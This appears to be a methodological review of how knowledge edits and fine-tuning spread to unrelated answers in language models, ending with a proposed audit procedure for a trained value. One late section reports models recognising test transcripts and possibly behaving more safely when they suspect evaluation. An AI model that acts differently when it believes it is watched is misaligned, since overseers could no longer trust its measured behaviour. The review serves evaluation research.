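In one of the paper's examples, an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria, so the expected language changes from English to Arabic. The calculation explains why "English" might become less likely, but it gives no reason to expect "Arabic" to become more likely. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether GradSim predicts correct updates.

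Qin and colleagues tested GradSim with ROME and MEMIT on RippleEdits, mainly on the popular edits, using GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. GradSim's correlation with success on the related questions reached 0.85. The results formed two clusters, which they interpret as successful and unsuccessful edits, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. They found no significant correlation on the preservation and relation-specificity tests, where answers should stay the same.

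They also examined three kinds of failure:

- **Negation.** After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar.
- **Over-rippling.** The edited model also gave "Syria" as DiCaprio's language. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit than the gradient for "Arabic".
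- **Other languages.** Edits to Baichuan, a model for Chinese and English, often failed to carry over from one language to the other. Here the similarity was close to zero.

The abstract links all three failures to low similarity, but the negation failure occurred at high similarity. That makes sense if GradSim tracks where an edit spreads, regardless of whether it should spread there. The answer to the negated question followed the edit when it shouldn't have, and the answer to the translated question stayed the same when it should have changed. An auditor therefore needs another way to determine which answers should change.

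### Graphical Impact Evaluation

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) looks for damage from an edit instead of correct updates. Its method, Graphical Impact Evaluation, turns each fact into an embedding (a list of numbers representing it) and links facts whose embeddings are similar. After an edit, it checks whether perplexity has risen on the facts linked to the edited one.

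They compared these links with the ordinary ones in a knowledge graph of 30,319 facts, and concluded that distance in the ordinary graph had no consistent relation to damage. Their results for 200 MEMIT edits to closely connected facts show the contrast:

| Distance from the edits | Change in perplexity, ordinary graph | Change in perplexity, similarity graph |
|---|---|---|
| One link | −0.66 | 1.18 |
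| Two links | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Not connected | 2.61 | −0.80 |

In the ordinary graph, the edits did the most damage to facts that had no connection to them, while in the similarity graph they did the most damage to the nearest facts. The pattern is less clear elsewhere in the results, and several other editing methods damaged the model so badly that after 50 edits it could no longer produce coherent sentences. All the experiments used GPT-2 XL.

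The method also counts every rise in perplexity as damage. If an edit changes Messi's club to Inter Miami, the model should assign a lower probability to "Messi's club is in France", but the method would count this as damage. Graphical Impact Evaluation can find affected facts, but someone still has to exclude the ones that should change.

### Closeness inside the model, tested again

GradSim and Graphical Impact Evaluation both date from 2024, and at least one later measure predicts change better than GradSim. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compares two facts by the model's internal signals at a single middle layer, just after the model has processed each fact's subject. This method needs no gradients and took about a third of the time GradSim did.

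They used five editors to test both measures on 1,000 pairs of facts. In each pair, one fact was edited and the other often came from an unrelated field. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how much the edit changed the log-probability of the second fact's original answer.

| Model | GradSim | Similarity of internal signals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
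| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

These correlations are probably higher than an auditor would get in practice, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that cover a wide range of measured effects, whereas most random pairs might show little change. Two of their tables also conflict on Llama 3. For a related measure of change, one gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 and the other gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what should be the same comparison. Even the lower figures are higher than GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47.

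GradSim predicted change in unrelated facts here but not in Qin and colleagues' preservation tests. One possible reason is that Qin and colleagues measured whether the probability rose or fell, while Baser and colleagues measured only how far it moved. If some entangled facts become more likely and others less likely, the changes can cancel out in Qin and colleagues' measure but not in Baser and colleagues'. The two studies also used different facts.

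Huang and colleagues tested five editors on GPT-J, looking separately at the facts that should change and those that should not. Wanted changes spread more often between facts that tended to move together in the model's weights, but this measure was less strongly linked to damage. Damage rose most clearly where the facts to be preserved were densely packed inside the model. Closeness to the edit was also associated with more damage. Wanted changes spread better to moderately close facts, but sometimes worse to very close ones. These are correlations in naturally occurring facts, but they suggest that no single internal measure will predict both wanted change and damage well.

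### Influence functions

Influence functions approach the problem from the training data. They estimate how a model's loss on a question would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. For an example z and a question z′, the estimate is:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and H is the Hessian, which describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Without H, the formula reduces to a product of two gradients, much like the GradSim calculation.

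Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by removing every training sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and training a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on all the data had learned the property, a good estimate should rank the removed sentences as influential. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the method, the property and the size of the model.

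The study tests whether influence functions can trace an answer back to its source. An auditor would want to predict which answers the training examples will disturb, and that use needs its own test. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which one influence method was worse than a simple word-matching search at finding texts that entail a given fact. So an example can strongly influence an answer without giving any reason for it.

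### New text that primes unrelated answers

Training a model on one surprising sentence can change what it says about unrelated subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. In one text, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

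The priming score is how many times more likely the keyword becomes in other contexts. If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rises from 0.001 to 0.02, the score for that prompt is 20.

The best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the new text before training. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand and rare when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held for each keyword separately, where the test prompts and the keyword's starting probability on them were the same, so rare words having more room to rise can't explain it.

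Priming was much weaker when the prompt was about a different theme, such as countries or jobs instead of colours. Semantic distance therefore helps to predict where the keyword will appear, and how surprising the training text is helps to predict how strong the priming will be. The number of inference hops predicts neither, because sand can't be inferred from joy.

### Predicting changes in behaviour

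Liu and colleagues found that, for values, internal signals predicted spread better than written descriptions did, though still weakly. Groups of values based on internal signals matched the measured effects of training 2.61 standard deviations better than random groups did, compared with 0.95 for an existing grouping based on descriptions and 1.62 for one based on theories of human values.

Part of the difficulty is that similarity is the same in both directions, while the effect of one behaviour on another can differ from the reverse effect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how 67 behaviours affect one another in three models. Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights alone, so the results may not carry over to training. Among pairs of behaviours with significant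 effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

No symmetric measure can predict both of those effects, and GradSim and the influence formula above are both symmetric. The similarity measures that Ong and colleagues tried are also symmetric, and they explained at most 23 per cent of the variation. A method that followed the steering direction through the model's later layers did better, correctly predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of the flagged cases.

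The size of a side effect also depended mainly on the behaviour being measured. Some behaviours shift easily whatever the intervention. A predictor can therefore look successful just by picking out unstable behaviours, even if it carries no information about their distance from the target.

Other work supports looking beyond the wording of the training data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict unintended changes before training. In one test on a Qwen model, keyword and semantic checks predicted no change. The paper's method predicted a rate of 23.2 per cent, and the actual rate after training was 63.4 per cent, so the method was useful as a warning but badly underestimated the rate.

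### Traces in unrelated decisions

Some effects of training are too remote to appear on any list of consequences. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on a task such as programming also changes some of its choices between ordinary words in unrelated passages. These choices carry information about the training, since a second model with the same starting weights became better at the original task after learning only from them. It also beat controls that broke the link between each passage and its word.

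No chain of inference leads from programming to a choice of word in a story, and the passages aren't close to programming in meaning either. The researchers again explain the spread by gradients, saying that a change in the weights shifts every preference that depends on them and that a small shift is enough to reverse a close choice.

Most of these reversals are harmless, and an auditor has no reason to look for all of them. But they show that an intervention can change answers that are logically and semantically unrelated to its target. A definition of spillover that counts any change at all is therefore too broad to be practical, so the auditor has to decide how large a change matters, and for which answers.

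### One axis or two

Inference distance is simple and people can check it, so there is a reasonable argument for using it alone and covering spillover with a fixed, unordered set of unrelated questions. That would be enough if damage were spread evenly. In most of the experiments above, however, damage was concentrated in some places, which a small random set of questions could easily miss.

The opposite proposal is to plot everything against closeness inside the model, because wanted and unwanted changes both pass through the same weights and one internal measure might predict both. The negation failures show why such a plot would be hard to interpret. A large change in a nearby answer could be exactly what the developer wanted or a serious error, and closeness doesn't distinguish the two.

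The evidence favours using two measures of distance. The auditor should use inference distance to order the probes whose answers ought to change, and people should decide in advance what the new answers should be. For probes whose answers ought to stay the same, the auditor should use an internal measure of closeness, or similarity of meaning if they can't see inside the model. When using similarity of meaning for values, the auditor should compare examples of behaviour rather than descriptions. Closeness should be calculated before the intervention so that any damage can't affect the order.

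An auditor who adds the second axis should still use random probes. Testing only the answers that a measure marks as vulnerable will overstate the average damage and miss any damage the measure doesn't predict, and a random sample corrects both problems.

A direct comparison could settle whether the second axis is worth the effort. Researchers would label a large set of probes beforehand for each of many interventions, recording the number of hops, the required change, the similarity of meaning and the closeness inside the model. They would also train copies of the model on unrelated material to see which answers change easily under any training. They could then test each measure on interventions and models that weren't used to choose it.

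If internal closeness predicted damage better than similarity of meaning did, after allowing for unstable answers, it should have its own axis. If neither measure predicted damage better than a list of unstable answers, that list and a random sample would be enough, and inference distance could be the only axis. If the number of hops did not help predict wanted changes once closeness was known, the internal measure could be used to order those probes as well, though people would still have to supply the right answers.

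Huang and colleagues' separate results for wanted and unwanted changes come closest to this test, but they cover only edited facts. For values, Liu and colleagues already have the measured effects and the internal similarities, but the test also needs a judgement, made before training, of which other values each intervention ought to change.

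## How to audit a behavioural or value change, step by step

An audit of a behaviour or value change has to start with a judgement about how far the change should spread, because there is no reference answer for how far a trait such as candour ought to reach. Nobody has yet tested the procedure proposed below as a whole. The closest working example is Kaplan's instrument for detecting drift, which compares fine-tuned models with a control but doesn't order its questions by inference distance.

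### An invented example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to admit its own mistakes when it writes code. In each training conversation, the model writes a faulty function, the user reports a failed test, and the model admits the fault is its own and explains it. The developer wants to instil a general value, so the model should also admit mistakes in other kinds of work.

Each probe is a conversation that already contains an earlier answer from the model. Every version of the model receives the same text, and the score is always the share of replies in which the model states that its earlier answer was wrong.

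| Level | Probe | Should admissions increase? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained situation | The model wrote a function that skips the last item in a list. The user reports a failed test. | Fully |
| Paraphrase | The function has the same fault, but the user asks why the total looks low. | Fully |
| Another task | The model translated "Tuesday" as "Thursday" in a letter. The user complains that nobody came to the meeting. | Fully |
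| One further fact | The model called a cake recipe nut-free. The recipe includes marzipan, and the user asks for a shopping list. | Fully |
| Conflict with another value | The model got a minor date wrong in a speech. The user is about to go on stage and asks for encouragement. | Slightly |
| False accusation | The model added some numbers correctly. The user insists that the total is wrong. | Not at all |
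| Unrelated task | The model wrote a sensible packing list. The user asks for it in alphabetical order. | Not at all |

The marzipan probe requires the model to supply the fact that marzipan contains almonds, so the auditor should also ask about that fact separately, as with two-step questions. The auditor includes a false accusation because that is where damage is most likely. A model could learn to concede whenever a user complains.

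At the paraphrase level, the auditor should vary the text before the question as well as the question's wording. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models by placing a passage about the old answer before the question. On one set of facts, the editor AlphaEdit scored 100 per cent on the usual test of whether an edit worked, but the model returned to the old answer in 72.5 per cent of cases when a Wikipedia summary of that answer came first. The cases were selected for being prone to this failure, so the typical rate is probably lower. The equivalent here would be a conversation in which the model has already defended its faulty function twice.

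### Values don't entail actions

The principle "admit your mistakes" doesn't determine what the model should tell a nervous speaker in the way that Messi's new club determines the answer about the river. Two careful people may disagree about whether the model should mention the wrong date, and about whether the speech is further from the training than the marzipan is. An auditor who is free to decide both questions could choose the answers that make the training look best.

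Independent raters remove most of that freedom. At least three people with no stake in the result should label every probe without seeing any model's reply. They should have a written statement of what the developer wants and give each probe two labels. The distance label records what differs from the nearest training example, such as the wording, the task, an added fact or a competing value. The other label records how much the answer should change, from "not at all" to "fully". With only one label, raters could easily assume that the answer to a distant probe should change less.

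The audit should report how well the raters agreed. Simple percentages flatter them, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) report a similar task in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Two of them judged whether each of 60 descriptions of a model's behaviour matched a given trait. They agreed on 77 per cent, but kappa was only 0.55, since they would have agreed on about half by chance. For ordered labels, weighted kappa counts "fully" versus "largely" as a smaller disagreement than "fully" versus "not at all".

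If the raters can't agree about the nervous speaker, the amount of change required at that level isn't settled. The audit should then give the plain rates and show what the reach would be under each rater's label. The objection therefore rules out a single reach score for many value conflicts. It is much weaker for the translated letter, where almost anyone who wants a candid model would want the same answer.

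Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right, and people from one company or country may share a blind spot. But the labels only have to record what the developer wanted the training to do. This audit can't show whether the developer should have wanted it.

### The procedure

1. Write down the purpose of the training, write the probes and collect the labels. Fix all three before training begins.
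2. Put every probe to the original model twice, to see how much its answers vary by chance.
3. Train the model. From the same starting point, train a sham control, which gets the same amount of training without the new behaviour.
4. Repeat both runs with at least three random seeds, which determine chance features of training such as the order of the examples.
5. To compare two training methods, choose saved versions that admit mistakes equally often in the trained situation, as in the matched comparison of programming models.
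6. Put the probes to every version under identical settings, with and without written reasoning.
7. Score the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and have people check a sample from each model.

Kaplan ran the second step on 40 combinations of model and settings. Two rounds with nothing changed between them typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about self-interest. Moving the unmodified model to another server also shifted its score by up to about 3 points, so an auditor should run all versions side by side.

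The sham control matters because harmless training can also change behaviour. Kaplan used correct medical advice as the control for harmful advice. After training on the correct advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and the rate for Qwen without written reasoning fell by 31 points. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and used only 35 requests, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, without the control, researchers could have attributed the whole drop in refusals after training on harmful advice to the advice being harmful.

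A good control is harder to design for the coding example. Replies that silently fix the bug would teach the model not to mention its mistakes, so it is better to train the control on the original model's own replies to the same conversations. This keeps the subject and the amount of training the same and should leave the rate of admissions roughly unchanged. It doesn't control for a change in writing style if another model wrote the real training replies.

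Results from one seed may not hold for another. Kaplan's two runs on entirely harmful advice lowered Qwen's score for declining extra resources and influence by 12.1 and 12.4 points. The close agreement is reassuring, but two runs are little evidence of how widely results could vary.

### Calculating reach and spillover

To calculate reach, the auditor has to turn the labels into numbers. Here "fully" means that the model should admit every mistake, "largely" means that it should close two thirds of the gap between the control's rate and 100 per cent, and "slightly" means one third. The control serves as the baseline:

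Reach = observed change ÷ required change = (trained − control) ÷ [weight × (100 − control)]

Spillover is the change on probes labelled "not at all", beyond the change in the control:

Spillover = (trained − original) − (control − original) = trained − control

The original model's rate cancels out, but reporting it lets readers see what the sham training did. The figures in this table are invented. The rates are percentages of replies that admit a mistake, and the changes are in percentage points.

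| Level | Original | Control | Trained | Observed change | Required change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained situation | 30 | 35 | 90 | 55 | 65 | Reach 0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 30 | 34 | 84 | 50 | 66 | Reach 0.76 |
| Another task | 25 | 28 | 64 | 36 | 72 | Reach 0.50 |
| One further fact | 18 | 20 | 44 | 24 | 80 | Reach 0.30 |
| Conflict | 8 | 10 | 31 | 21 | 30 | Reach 0.70 |
| False accusation | 15 | 18 | 33 | 15 | 0 | Spillover 15 |
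| Unrelated task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Spillover 1 |

Reach falls from 0.50 for other tasks to 0.30 when the model also needs a further fact, but this drop may come mainly from whether the user complains. In the false accusations, where a user complains about a correct answer, the trained model concedes 15 points more often than the control. The user also complains about the translated letter, so perhaps 15 of the 36 points for other tasks come from the same habit. The user with the cake recipe, which tests the further fact, doesn't complain, so a model can't pass that probe just by giving in. Subtracting the 15 points from the other tasks would leave 21 out of 72, a reach of 0.29, so on this rough estimate the extra fact made no difference.

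The reach of 0.70 in the conflict cases depends on the label. If the raters had chosen "largely" instead of "slightly", the required change would be 60 points and the reach 0.35. Reach can also exceed 1. With the label "slightly", a rate of 70 per cent at this level would give a reach of 2, meaning that the model's candour with nervous speakers had increased by twice as much as the raters wanted.

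An average over all the levels would hide most of this. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two kinds of behaviour while the overall score for seven kinds didn't move.

### How many probes

With 200 probes per level and rates near 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two models' rates is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or 0.05. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about ten points. This formula treats the two sets of replies as unpaired, as if each model had answered different questions.

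The margin is narrower when rates are near zero. In the invented table, the 15-point spillover on false accusations has a margin of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 1-point spillover on unrelated tasks has a margin of about 3 points, so the true figure could be zero or as high as 4. Reach is least precise where the required change is small. In the conflict cases, the observed change has a margin of about 8 points, a quarter of the 30 points required, so the reach could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.95.

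The audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points here, so a margin of ten points doesn't mean that it will usually detect a ten-point change. Detecting a seven-point change equally often takes four times as many probes.

Every model answers the same probes, so the auditor can reduce the margin of error by comparing the replies probe by probe. If two models have equal overall rates and give different results on only a fifth of the probes, the margin falls from ten points to about six.

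Rewording the same question many times helps much less than it seems to. Kaplan used six wordings of each question, and because the answers to them were similar, the variance of a comparison was up to three times what independent answers would give. In the worst case, 200 probes made this way would be only as informative as 67 independent ones, with a margin of about 17 points. Kaplan therefore calculated the margins by resampling whole questions instead of single wordings. With 30 questions on self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points in the reasoning model, which gave nearly the same answer every time, and about 8 to 11 points in Llama.

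### Looking for effects that nobody listed

A fixed list of probes can only detect changes that its writers thought of. No list for the coding example would include a question about Albania, and yet Albania is the sort of thing that turned up when Pope and colleagues searched for side effects without a list. They published an automated method for this in May 2026. It has three stages:

1. The original and modified models answer the same prompts, which the researchers have grouped by topic.
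2. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model then reads the hypothesis along with new answers, one at a time, and scores from 0 to 100 how well each fits the original model. It isn't told which model wrote them.
3. A language model summarizes the hypotheses that passed the test and looks for common themes.

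A hypothesis passes if it helps the second model tell the original model's answers from the modified model's. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the modified one. Guessing gives 0.5. Some hypotheses will pass by luck when many are tested, so Pope and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass to 5 per cent. The cost was about nine cents per hypothesis.

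The researchers first tested the method on changes they had made by prompting a Gemini model to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as a belief in Hinduism or an interest in music. In every run, at least one hypothesis from an unrelated topic identified the hidden trait, and on average 65 per cent of the topics produced such a hypothesis. But prompted personas are probably easier to spot than the side effects of most training, and the method found some traits much less often than others. It identified opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10 per cent of topics, apparently because the model tended to avoid expressing it.

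They then applied the method to three Llama models that had undergone real interventions. The first model's developers had trained it on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Pope and colleagues made ten ROME edits to the second. The third had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Statements about personality and opinions (135 hypotheses) | Unfinished Wikipedia sentences (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
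|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

As expected, the model trained on reasoning stayed on topic better. It was also more likely to describe itself as an AI without personal goals and to reject harm and deception. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these habits from DeepSeek's model along with the reasoning.

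The ROME edits raised accuracy on the edited facts from 35.8 to 98.3 per cent. But the edited model also made unrelated remarks about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it more often justified harm or dominance. One of the ten edits had named Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where a man died. A fixed test built from the same statements about personality, which compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", had shown almost no change.

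The model that had unlearned Harry Potter hardly changed on personality or misconceptions. When completing Wikipedia sentences, it left more blanks and made more factual errors, but the difference was slight, with an average AUC of 0.59.

A hypothesis that passes isn't necessarily true in every detail, because it often combines several differences and may pass because of only one. The results also depend on which model scores the hypotheses. For the ROME edits, an average of 29.3 hypotheses per set of prompts passed with the main scorer, compared with 14.0 and 16.7 with two others. For the unlearned model, the average fell from 3.3 to less than one, so the evidence of damage is weak.

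The comparison also had no sham control. The references to Albania probably come from the content of the edits, but the willingness to justify harm could come from editing the weights, whatever the content. Ten edits that restate facts the model already knows would help separate the effect of the content from the effect of editing.

In the coding audit, this search should compare the trained model with the control. It should also use many kinds of prompt, since the unlearned model's errors appeared almost entirely in one of the three sets. Pope and colleagues' method examines typical answers, most of them cut off at 112 tokens, so it will miss rare failures and problems that develop over a long conversation. The auditor should turn any theme the search finds into a new set of fixed probes and try them on models trained with other seeds.

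### Probes that the training data already contain

A developer who removed every probe from the training data may still have trained on the same problems in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 for such duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They found at least one for every problem in a basic programming test and for 76 per cent of the problems in a harder one. No standard filter they tried would have removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

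They also trained Olmo on reworded copies of half the questions in a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on those questions and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. It did not rise on a related test, but Olmo was close to guessing there, so this is weak evidence that nothing carried over. The gain on the unseen half shows that setting aside some of the probes isn't enough when all of them come from the same source.

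Audits of values are especially vulnerable to this because a developer may use one language model to write both the training conversations and the probes. The two sets could then share the same kind of bug or complaint, and a high reach would show only that the model had learned that pattern. Different people or models should write the probes. The auditor should then search the training data for the conversations most similar to each probe and have a language model check the closest matches for duplicates. When the study compared such a judge with human labels, the judge recognized at least 96 per cent of exact and equivalent duplicates but missed more of the partial ones.

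### Errors by the judge

A language model usually has to score the replies, and its mistakes distort the measured change. Let q₁ be the share of real admissions that the judge recognizes and q₀ the share of other replies that it correctly rejects. If the true rate is θ, the judge will report:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that misses 10 per cent of correct answers and accepts 30 per cent of wrong ones. If that judge scored admissions with the same error rates, it would report a true rate of 20 per cent as 42, and a true rate of 60 per cent as 66. A real increase of 40 points would look like 24. The auditor can correct for this by having people label a sample of replies, estimating both error rates and solving for θ:

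θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This works only if the estimates fit both models. Suppose the true rate of admissions stays at 40 per cent, but the trained model often opens with "Sorry about that" without admitting anything. If this leads the judge to wrongly accept 30 per cent of the replies that admit nothing, up from 10 per cent, while it still recognizes 90 per cent of real admissions, the reported rate will rise from 42 to 54 per cent.

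Errors like these can reverse the result of a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Applying one shared correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. In the coding audit, people should therefore label a separate sample from each model.

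Apologies are known to bias judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judges pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology, and asked which was safer. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic answer almost every time, while Command R tended to prefer the other. When the answers came from two different models, adding an apology shifted the results by up to 15 points.

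Those judges are now old, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger judges are less biased. But one of the best judges it compared still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. Scoring one reply at a time avoids this order effect but doesn't remove the preference for apologies. In the coding example, the judge's instructions should count a reply as an admission only if it identifies the mistake. The auditor can test whether apologies still affect the scores by adding them to, or removing them from, replies that people have already labelled.

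### Models that recognize a test

A model may admit mistakes because the conversation looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time. The newest model from each of the three major companies did best.

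It is less clear how often models act on this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a measurable effect on safety in open models. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in open models' written reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely after learning about tests in training, even when they never mention being tested. Counting such mentions is therefore not enough.

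Two judges gave Kaplan's probes an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how test-like they were. But among the 30 questions about self-interest, the more test-like ones showed no more or less drift than the others.

The control offers some protection, because a tendency to behave better in tests will raise both models' scores. It doesn't help if the trained model has learned to admit mistakes only when a conversation looks like a test, which could easily happen if all the training conversations follow one template. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends varying the templates and rewriting test questions to look like real use.

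The earlier answers in the probes matter too. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. In the coding audit, the faulty functions should therefore be ones that the original model wrote, and if possible some should come from real conversations whose users have agreed to their use. The auditor should then check whether reach is lower on the probes that look least like a test.

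### Refusals and missing answers

A reply that doesn't admit a mistake may deny it, avoid the subject or refuse to continue. Suppose the original model admits 80 mistakes in 200 probes and denies the other 120. The trained model also admits 80, but it denies 60 and refuses to answer the other 60. It still admits mistakes in 40 per cent of all probes, but in 57 per cent of the probes it answers. An auditor who dropped the refusals would report a gain of 17 percentage points, although the model admits no more mistakes than before.

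Refusals can also hide spillover. A model that refuses to discuss any complaint will never confess to a mistake it didn't make, so it will look perfect on the false accusations even though it is much less useful.

Training can change how often a model answers at all. The unmodified Qwen model in Kaplan's study almost never ran out of space while reasoning, but after training on correct medical advice it did so at least once on 30 per cent of the probes. Kaplan repeated those questions up to three times and reported the unanswered ones separately. The scorer also assigned replies based on a misreading of the question to one of the usual categories. When Kaplan set these replies aside, the main findings held, but three marginal results disappeared, including a six-point effect of risky financial advice on Qwen.

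The coding audit should count admissions, denials, evasions, refusals and missing answers separately for each level and each model. The denominator for reach should be all the probes.
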